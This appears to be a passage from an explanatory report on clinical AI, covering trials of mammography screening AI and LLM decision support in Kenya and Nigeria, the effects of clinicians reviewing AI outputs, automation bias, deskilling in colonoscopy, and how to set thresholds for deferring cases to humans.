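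MASAI supports using one radiologist instead of two when the score is below 10. It gives no direct evidence about removing the radiologist altogether, because a radiologist read every examination. The results may not apply in other settings, because the trial used one AI product and one make of X-ray machine in a programme that already recalled few women, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience.

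Many Swedish regions have started using AI support. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Lund University that starting is "a rather low bar" and mainly involves integrating the software into existing computer systems. The London services' experience suggests that a new site should also plan to check the cutoff.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to ask, provide much of Kenya's primary care. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of its officers AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o, the same model that ran MIRA. The tool checks the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green signal for no concern, yellow for advice the officer can open, or red for a critical problem.

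Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. The AI tool displayed a yellow box with an instruction to check his heart because his heart rate was high. Njeri heard a murmur through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

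Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether such help improves patients' health in general. They randomised clinical officers instead of patients, because an officer who used the tool with one patient might apply what they learned from it to the next. Of 103 officers at 16 clinics, 52 had AI Consult and 51 used the same record system without it. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and analysed 9,347 of them.

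The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know which officers had the tool decided what counted as a failure.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (95% confidence interval: 45% lower to 8% higher). Neither comparison shows a reliable difference, but it is odd that failure was more common with AI before adjustment and less common after it.

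The likely reason is that the two groups of officers were spread differently across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with AI saw 329 of the trial's patients and officers without it saw 24. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example shows how this can make AI look harmful overall even if it helps at every clinic. Suppose treatment fails for 1% of patients at a quiet clinic and 4% at a busy one, and AI cuts both rates by a quarter. If officers with AI see 1,000 patients at the quiet clinic and 3,000 at the busy one, their overall failure rate is 2.4%. If officers without AI see 3,000 at the quiet clinic and 1,000 at the busy one, their overall rate is only 1.75%.

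The adjusted figure is therefore fairer, and the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. But the figure is uncertain because there were fewer than 200 failures in all. Michigan Public reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" and notes that it was not statistically significant. The 23% comes from the adjusted odds, although the raw number of failures was slightly higher with AI.

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which was an ambitious target for a tool that comments on notes. Their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

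The notes clearly improved. When physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds that they gave a better rating to the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 70% higher if the officer had AI. AI did not clearly change whether patients with fever received the right antibiotics, or the treatment of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the LLM cost 4 cents.

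The officers often did not follow the advice. Reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers thought the officer's choice was justified only 28% of the time. Some of those choices may have been better than the reviewers could tell from the record, since the officer was with the patient. Even so, a tool can't prevent many treatment failures if clinicians act on only part of its good advice.

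### Fewer errors without better outcomes

An earlier study at the Penda clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), reported a much clearer success. It compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians read records from the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The study's researchers came from Penda and from OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, so the later trial was a useful check on its results.

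The two results are compatible. Korom and colleagues calculated that AI Consult prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits. Together with the 16% reduction, this implies that the reviewing physicians found diagnostic errors in about 35 of every 100 visits without the tool and 29 with it. In the later trial, only about two patients in 100 had a treatment failure, so most errors that a reviewer would identify evidently don't lead to a bad outcome within two weeks. Many primary care patients have infections that clear up regardless of what the clinician records, and an error in treating high blood pressure may take years to cause harm.

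The expected effect is also small. If treatment failures had fallen by 16% along with the diagnostic errors, the rate would have dropped from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17. A trial designed to detect a drop to 10 would probably miss that. Korom and colleagues saw a possible sign of this problem in follow-up calls, where 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not significant.

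Penda also worked harder to get clinicians to use the tool in the earlier study than in the randomised trial, where officers received no extra incentive to follow it. The effect in the earlier study grew after Penda began this push. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians used an older version in only 46.8% of consultations over three months in 2024. Penda then rebuilt the tool to run automatically.

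Another possible explanation is that some of the improvement was in the notes and not in the care. AI Consult comments on the same notes that the reviewers graded, so an officer who adds a missing symptom after a prompt may get a better grade without treating the patient any differently. Korom and colleagues measured a 22% fall in treatment errors when an LLM, GPT-4.1, did the grading, and a 13% fall when physicians did.

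### Checking the advice against the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation directly by asking doctors who had met the patients. The study took place at two outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with 21 community health workers, who also have three years of training. A health worker examined each patient, drafted a plan, and revised it after receiving comments from an LLM. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient. Neither the health worker's plan nor the LLM's comments affected the patient's care.

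Afterwards the physician rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even when the physician had not ordered them. The test results gave the study a measure that didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

The health workers liked the advice and used it to change the diagnosis in 41% of notes, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. According to laboratory results, the advice led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add negative tests for the other two conditions. It did not significantly increase the number of illnesses they detected.

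Across the three studies, the verdict depended on how close the evidence was to the patient:

| Study | Who or what provided the verdict | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | Physicians reading records | 16% fewer diagnostic errors |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Physicians reading records | Better diagnoses, notes and plans |
| Abaluck and colleagues | Academic physicians reading notes | Better plans |
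| Abaluck and colleagues | Physicians who had examined the patient | Little or no improvement |
| Abaluck and colleagues | Laboratory tests | No significant rise in detection |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Patients' health over 14 days | No significant difference |

An LLM that reads notes has only the information written in them. If the health worker failed to ask about a symptom, the LLM may give sensible advice based on incomplete information. Abaluck and colleagues tested this by giving the LLM the symptoms that the physician had recorded. Its advice improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians', so missing information was only part of the problem.

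The health workers did little to filter out poor recommendations either. They could reject any of the LLM's suggestions, but lacked the knowledge to tell which ones to reject. The LLM made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and these were about as likely to move the tests and prescriptions away from the physician's plan as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of them, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that agreed with the physician.

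The Nigerian study is limited because it is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed and because its on-site physicians' plans were not always right. The health workers said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician, so many of the cases were harder than those they usually handle alone. A tool might do more good on the routine cases, or with clinicians trained well enough to judge its advice.

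Njeri's case also suggests that an LLM may help more by prompting clinicians to examine or question a patient again than by commenting on a finished plan. The yellow box prompted her to go back to the baby for information that wasn't in the notes, and she recognized the heart defect herself from the sound she heard.

### When patients use the AI themselves

Jonathan Chen of Stanford, who was not involved in the Kenyan trial, told Michigan Public that an AI tool could eventually deal with patients directly, and that AI may help most by giving people timely access to care. Someone who lives hours from a clinic might benefit more from a moderately good chatbot than a Nairobi patient does from a second check on a clinical officer's work.

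The African studies are a poor guide to how well chatbots work when people use them without a clinician. In all of the studies, a trained person examined the patient and chose what to record. A parent who typed in the baby's symptoms might not have measured his heart rate, and could not have followed up a suggestion to listen for a murmur. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone to stay at home, no clinician sees the case unless that person, who has the least medical knowledge, decides to seek human review.

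AMIE also talks to patients directly. Wei Xing noted that, with real patients, its plans were less practical and cost-effective than the doctors'. A plan can follow every guideline and still include a test the patient can't afford or a clinic visit they can't get to.

### Deaths

Breast screening is meant to prevent deaths from breast cancer, but MASAI has reported only cancers, recalls and workload. Interval cancers are a reasonable stand-in for deaths because they tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the subtypes with a worse outlook (43 against 59). These numbers are small, and Gommers and colleagues present them only descriptively. Showing that fewer women die would take many more years of follow-up and perhaps more participants.

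In the Kenyan trial, six patients died and there were 27 hospital admissions. An independent review found no link between AI Consult and any of these events. In total, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were admitted. These numbers are far too small to show a difference.

Six deaths among 9,691 patients is about 6 per 10,000. At that rate, the standard formula for comparing two rates gives about 1.1 million patients for a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in deaths. Detecting a halving would take about 150,000 patients, and randomising by clinician would raise both figures. On a hospital ward where 5% of patients die, a trial would need only about 13,500 patients to detect a one-fifth reduction. Such wards are therefore a better place than primary care to test whether diagnostic AI saves lives.

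Rare harm is just as hard to rule out. The trial found no AI-related serious events among 4,693 patients. Under the rule of thumb for tests with no failures, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3/4,693, or about 6 per 10,000, which is as high as the trial's death rate from all causes. Agweyu and colleagues say their results do not establish that care with the tool is equally safe. They also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment, who are the most likely to die from a wrong or late answer.

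## What changes when a clinician checks the AI's answer

A clinician who can overrule an AI catches some of its errors but can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Most of an accurate AI's answers are right, so the clinician has far more chances to introduce an error than to correct one. Regulators who want clinicians to approve AI outputs assume that this review makes care safer.

### When review adds errors

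A simple model shows when checking helps. It is an illustration and does not come from any of the studies below.

Suppose an AI system answers a yes-or-no question and gets a share *e* of cases wrong. A clinician checks every answer, corrects a share *c* of the AI's errors and wrongly overturns a share *w* of its right answers. Review removes *c* × *e* of the errors and adds *w* × (1 − *e*) new ones, so it lowers the error rate only if:

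*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

The two sides are equal when the AI's error rate is *w* / (*c* + *w*). For a reviewer who corrects half of the AI's errors and overturns one right answer in 20, that rate is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. The table shows how this reviewer changes the results of 1,000 cases.

| AI error rate | AI errors | Errors corrected | New errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
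| 20% | 200 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 5% | 50 | 25 | 47.5 | 72.5 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 49 | 59 |

The reviewer is equally good in every row, but review removes 60 errors per 1,000 cases with the worst AI and adds 39 with the best.

The reviewer is in effect a test for AI errors, with a sensitivity of *c* and a specificity of 1 − *w*. As in screening for a rare cancer, many positives are false when errors are rare. When the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, only about a third of this reviewer's overrides are correct (25 of 72.5).

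Review can still reduce total harm when it adds more errors than it removes. At an AI error rate of 5%, it removes 25 errors and adds 47.5. If each error removed would have done three times as much harm as each one added, review prevents 75 units of harm and causes 47.5. Review reduces total harm whenever that ratio is above 1.9. A radiologist who catches cancers that the software missed, but also recalls some patients unnecessarily, could easily meet that condition. A radiologist who dismisses the software's correct warnings as false alarms would be adding the more harmful kind of error.

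In practice, hospitals rarely know *c* or *w*. They can count overrides, but separating the good ones from the bad requires the true diagnosis, which may take years to emerge. The two shares also vary from case to case, and a scan that is hard for the software to classify may also be hard for the radiologist.

### Teams compared with people or AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to what a reviewing clinician does.

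On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

A clinic deciding whether to give its doctors an AI tool needs to compare doctors using AI with doctors alone, but one deciding whether to have a doctor check an AI's answers needs to compare the team with the AI alone. When the AI performed better than people, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. When people performed better than the AI, the team outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations.

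Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design, and an AI with the same accuracy, for different tasks. Two of them came out in opposite ways:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was wrong in 27% of cases in both tasks. Participants reduced the error rate to 10% in the bird task, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors, or 63%. In the hotel review task, they must have introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, a hypothesis that fits both results. If they are right, review may work least well where the AI is better than the available staff, which is where hospitals have the most reason to use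 it.

The average does not apply directly to a hospital. Results varied greatly between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers. The studies appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so few could have involved today's LLMs. Still, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, which is discouraging for designers because both are common proposals for helping reviewers spot mistakes.

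Liu and colleagues analysed 52 clinical studies in 2025. According to the abstract in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, AI can improve clinicians' performance, but teams of clinicians and AI rarely do better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Teams also did better when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case before seeing the output.

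*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, is more positive. It reports that most studies found benefits for human-AI teams, but that these depended on training, how well the tool fitted the work, and whether clinicians trusted it to the right degree. Most of the studies measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. Also, even if clinicians do better with AI, the two together may not do better than the AI alone.

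Having people work with AI may be justified if it saves time, even if it doesn't improve accuracy. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a randomised comparison of two ways to screen cancer patients' records for research trials. People working with AI were as accurate as people reading the charts manually, but much faster.

However, *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that a team led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that combining human expertise with AI models gave the most accurate open-ended diagnoses, because the two make different mistakes. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* cites a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which physicians' input improved AI models' performance on complex cases. MIRA and the specialists in the Dresden study also failed on different patients. Combining answers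 can improve accuracy when the mistakes differ, but a clinician reviewing a single output still has to recognise which answer is wrong.

### An LLM as first or second opinion

In an early trial, access to an LLM seemed to give doctors almost no help. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. The graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

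Clinicians scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The physicians may not have received the same advice that GPT-4 produced when tested alone, so the results don't establish that they ignored good advice. The researchers refined the prompt over several attempts when testing GPT-4 alone, whereas the physicians decided for themselves what to ask. GPT-4's score also came from only three runs of the six cases. Its estimated lead over physicians without AI was 16 points, with a confidence interval of 2 to 30 points.

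Several of the same researchers then changed how physicians and the LLM worked together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, list where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the clinician's, and comment on each diagnosis. They randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see the AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. The cases and scoring were the same as in the earlier trial.

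Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when it answered second, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The difference between the two orders could be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9% better, a statistically significant difference.

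The trial had no separate group without AI, so the 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the 43 clinicians who got the AI's opinion second. Some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again, since nobody asked clinicians to reconsider without AI. This doesn't affect the group that saw the AI first, although the baseline came from different clinicians.

When the AI gave the second opinion, it was effectively checking the clinician. Scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8%), usually by one point. The AI also helped clinicians avoid their worst answers, which is valuable if those are the most likely to hurt someone.

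Neither group scored higher than the AI alone. Everett and colleagues report the AI's score as 90% in their summary, 87% in the main results and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. No difference between the AI and either group was statistically significant. The trial therefore supports giving AI to these clinicians, but provides no evidence that the clinicians improved the AI's answers.

A second opinion should also be independent, and the AI's may not have been. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, but only 3% when the AI did. Everett and colleagues suspect that the AI anchored on the clinician's answer, just as a clinician may anchor on the AI's. If a doctor enters a wrong diagnosis and the software repeats it, the agreement is falsely reassuring. Withholding the doctor's answer until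 the AI has finished would keep the AI from anchoring on it.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. In the model, it lowers *c* because the reviewer lets errors through. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's answer even when the machine is known to be more accurate. It raises *w*.

Review improves only when clinicians get better at telling the AI's good outputs from its bad ones. If a hospital just tells its staff to trust the AI less, they will catch more of its errors but also overturn more of its right answers. Telling them to trust it more has the opposite effect, and a reviewer who accepts every answer will never correct a wrong one.

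The cleanest way to study automation bias is to give people advice that the researchers know is wrong. Life.hu, a Hungarian news site, describes an experiment on 111 novice medical students in which misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate. The students' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right. Experienced doctors' knowledge helps them resist bad advice, so the effect probably isn't the same size for them. But the result about confidence is worrying for any system that relies on reviewers to look harder when they feel unsure. In Everett and colleagues' trial, about 96% of the clinicians said that the AI's recommendations increased their confidence in their diagnoses, including some whose answers had got worse.

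Even when the AI gives no wrong advice, people may also look less carefully because they expect it to catch whatever they miss. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which physicians became significantly worse at finding cancers on mammograms when they expected AI support. In another, doctors searching the bowel for polyps moved their eyes less when software was marking polyps for them.

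Clinicians accept some wrong answers for reasons that have little to do with psychology. A doctor in the position of Toro-Tobon's endocrinologist might doubt an output and still accept it, because overriding it brings paperwork and legal risk.

Algorithm aversion is harder to demonstrate, because rejecting advice is often sensible. The Kenyan clinical officers who disregarded red alerts may have seen something in the patient that justified it, and the physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial could not have known that GPT-4 would score 92% on those cases, so neither group is a clear example.

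Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, suggest that algorithm aversion may explain why polyp-marking software helped inexperienced doctors but not experienced ones. The experienced doctors may have been less enthusiastic about a tool meant to improve their performance. Some endoscopists found the software's sound signal especially disturbing, and false markings could be exhausting. If most markings are false, ignoring them is partly reasonable, and the remedy is to reduce false markings rather than tell doctors to trust the software.

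### Do doctors lose skill?

A clinician must know what the right answer should look like to catch an AI error. Deskilling, the loss of a person's unaided skill after relying on AI, could therefore make review less effective over time. In the model, if the share of AI errors a reviewer corrects falls from 50% to 40%, the break-even error rate rises from about 9% to 11%. The hospital would also have a weaker fallback if the software stopped working.

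The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. After that, the centres used the software for some examinations and not others, assigned at random by date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

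The doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 (including those with AI) in the second. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. The drop was also largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall anyway. Venet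 Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that there are several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, higher than without AI in the same period but lower than the doctors had achieved before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues see this as a sign that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. That is possible, but a change in patients or workload is at least as natural an explanation for the decline, since doctors did worse than before even with the software on. The study also found no change in the number of advanced adenomas per examination, the kind that matters most, although these were too rare for a precise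 comparison.

In the Norwegian study by Pedersen and colleagues, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven of the doctors were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous examinations. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger, so its percentages can't be compared directly with the Polish ones.

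| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors using AI was statistically significant. After adjustment, neither group was clearly better or worse after AI than before it. Three of the experienced doctors improved and three declined.

The Norwegian and Polish studies measured different things, although some people treat the Norwegian result as a refutation of the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. That would help a doctor who moves to a hospital without AI, but it would do little for a hospital that uses AI every day and needs its doctors to notice when the AI fails.

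The Norwegian study could also have missed a real loss. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the software and may never have depended on it. Their confidence interval still allows a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and an average of 17 months passed between the first and last phases, so normal improvement could have hidden some decline. Some of them did very few examinations after the AI was removed, and one did only 14.

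Yuichi Mori co-authored both studies, which are the best evidence on each side. Deskilling during everyday use seems plausible, but nobody has yet shown that AI caused it in these doctors or that it lasts. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work both with and without AI, in random order.

Doctors don't need to keep every old skill. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery didn't know how to open an abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they don't need to. The comparison with AI works for skills that the new method replaces, but it is weaker for a doctor whose job is to check the AI, because a meaningful check requires the old skill.

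### Making review effective

Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argue in a commentary that a clinician's involvement alone does not count as oversight. The commentary grew out of work by Duke Health and the Erasmus medical centre in Rotterdam. According to Duke Health, hospitals should plan for the commentary's four conditions from a system's purchase to its retirement, instead of depending on each clinician's vigilance.

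Each condition addresses a failure in the evidence:

- Knowledge has to include where the AI tends to fail, because general familiarity with AI gives a reviewer no way to tell a bad output from a good one.
- Time is expensive. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first in Everett and colleagues' trial spent an average of ten and a half minutes on each case. A hospital that allows one minute can't expect the same results.
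- Authority has to be usable. If overriding the AI takes a written defence and accepting it takes a click, the clinician has authority only on paper.
- The ability to intervene depends on timing, since a correction is no use after the treatment has taken effect.

A hospital could meet all four conditions and still have reviewers who make the AI's results worse, and it would find out only by testing them. One way would be to mix old cases with known diagnoses into a training session, including some that the AI got wrong, and count how many errors each clinician corrects and how many right answers each one overturns. Afterwards, the clinicians should see their results, because a reviewer who never finds out which overrides were right has little chance to improve. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) responds to Vaccaro and colleagues' findings by arguing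 that researchers need to build learning into their experiments and test its effect.

It is less clear whether clinicians should see the AI's answer before or after forming their own view. Both the 52-study review and, for the most important decisions, Everett and colleagues' trial favour showing it early. But these are average results, and an AI that is usually right will raise the average of people who follow it. Clinicians who form their own view first may still be better able to catch the AI's rare errors, especially tests and treatments it leaves out. A hospital would have to measure those errors separately to find out.

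Delayed sign-off is meant to give the reviewer more time. Google researchers have tested it with actors as patients, using a version of AMIE called guardrailed AMIE. The system interviews the patient and drafts a diagnosis and a plan, but it may not give individual medical advice. A physician can edit the draft later, and nothing goes to the patient until the physician signs off. This meets the condition on intervention and removes the pressure of a patient waiting in the room. But the physician starts from the AI's draft and its account of the interview, so anchoring remains possible, and a symptom the AI never asked about may not appear in either. The delay also makes delayed sign-off unsuitable for emergencies.

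Law professor W. Nicholson Price II of the University of Michigan would rely much less on individual clinicians to catch AI errors, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. He argues that regulators leave part of that job to hospitals and doctors, and that smaller hospitals without specialist staff pass their share on to their doctors. Most of those doctors have neither the time nor the expertise to do it, and studies have found that they often fail to identify flawed or biased models even with tools designed to expose the problem.

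Price gives the example of an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that worked well at the hospital where it was developed but failed elsewhere. It had learned to recognise features of that hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray at a time would have had trouble discovering this, because each error would look like an ordinary mistake. Someone comparing results across hospitals could see the problem much more easily.

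In the short term, Price wants hospitals and regulators to give reviewing clinicians a clear, limited job, with training and continuing support. In the long term, he wants developers to show that their systems work with minimal supervision, including in places with few medical experts. After approval, specialists would audit random samples of cases, rather than a clinician checking every one.

The strongest argument for Price's proposal is that testing a system without expert review gives a clinic an accurate measure of how the system performs when review fails. Developers who assume that a vigilant doctor will check the system's answers can leave weaknesses for that doctor to fix. The proposal could also help clinics that have no specialist to do the checking.

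Random audits find rare errors slowly. If an AI system is wrong in one case out of 200 and specialists check 100 random cases a month, a given month's sample has a 61% chance (0.995 to the power of 100) of containing no errors. When an audit does find an error, the patient may already have received the wrong treatment. Audits are therefore better suited to detecting a system that has started to fail often than to protecting individual patients from rare mistakes.

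## Choosing which cases go to a human

If clinicians can't usefully check every case, a hospital has to choose which ones they check. For a task the AI is allowed to perform, the hospital usually does this by setting a cutoff on the AI's score. The right cutoff depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how well the clinician would handle the case.

### The action threshold

Suppose an AI system estimates that a woman has a probability *p* of having breast cancer, and it can either recall her for further tests or clear her. Clearing her does harm only if she has cancer, so the expected harm is *p* × harm of a miss. Recalling her does harm only if she is healthy, so the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × harm of a false alarm. The two are equal at the action threshold:

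*p*\* = harm of a false alarm / (harm of a false alarm + harm of a miss)

When a woman's probability of cancer is above *p*\*, recalling her does less harm on average than clearing her. If a missed cancer is 100 times as harmful as a needless recall, *p*\* is 1/101, or about 1%. Among women exactly at this threshold, the system would recall 100 healthy women for every cancer it found.

These weights are illustrative. If a miss counts as 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. Choosing real weights is an ethical judgement. Research can measure how much a late diagnosis shortens lives and how long the anxiety of a recall lasts, but not how many anxious weeks are as bad as a death. A woman whose mother died of breast cancer may answer differently from a health service with a long queue for biopsies. A hospital that accepts a vendor's default cutoff also accepts the weights behind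 it, even if nobody wrote them down. The same formula can set an alert cutoff for cows, with the animal's suffering and the farmer's losses as the harms.

### Adding the option to defer

In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow published *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, about machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters. Under Chow's reject rule, a machine gives no answer when the risk of a wrong one outweighs the harm of declining. In medicine, declining means deferring the case to a person. The system clears the patient, recalls her or defers, whichever has the lowest expected harm. Deferring also does some harm, because it leaves the radiologist less time for other cases.

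If each review carries a penalty of 0.2, five reviews are as bad as one needless recall. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, the penalty for deferral is always 0.2. The expected penalty for clearing a woman is 100*p*, which is less than 0.2 when *p* is below 0.2%. The expected penalty for recalling her is 1 − *p*, which is less than 0.2 when *p* is above 80%. The AI therefore clears cases below 0.2%, recalls those above 80% and defers the rest.

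Real reviewers make mistakes. If this one misses 15% of cancers and wrongly recalls 3% of healthy women, the expected harm of deferral becomes:

0.2 + 0.15 × 100*p* + 0.03 × (1 − *p*) = 0.23 + 14.97*p*

This equals the harm of clearing when *p* is about 0.3% and the harm of recalling when *p* is about 4.8%. Only cases between those limits should go to the reviewer. The table gives the expected harm of each option for four women.

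| Probability of cancer | Clear | Recall | Defer to a perfect reviewer | Defer to the imperfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 10.00 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.73 |
| 90% | 90.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 13.70 |

The reviewer's mistakes barely change the lower limit, but they cut the upper one from 80% to 4.8%. For the woman with a 10% risk, the chance that the reviewer dismisses a real cancer adds 1.5 to the expected harm, which is more than the total harm of recalling her.

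Many screening services would still refuse to let software recall women with a 5% chance of cancer, since 19 out of 20 would be healthy. They may think a needless recall is more than a hundredth as bad as a missed cancer, or that their radiologists miss fewer than 15% of cancers. Both objections are reasonable, and accepting either would widen the band of cases sent to a human.

The lower limit matters more for workload. With 6 cancers per 1,000 women, the average risk is 0.6%, so the AI can clear a woman only if her mammogram lowers her estimated risk to less than half the average. MASAI used AI more cautiously, with the risk score only determining whether a mammogram got one reader or two. The example also assumes that the reviewer is as likely to miss one cancer as another, which won't be true if radiologists and the AI miss the same faint tumours.

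### Calibration and confident errors

The method works only if the AI's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the women given a 1% probability have cancer. Many systems produce a score that isn't a probability. A MASAI risk score of 5, for example, did not mean a 5% chance of cancer. Developers can convert such scores into probabilities by grouping past cases with similar scores and counting how many patients turned out to be ill.

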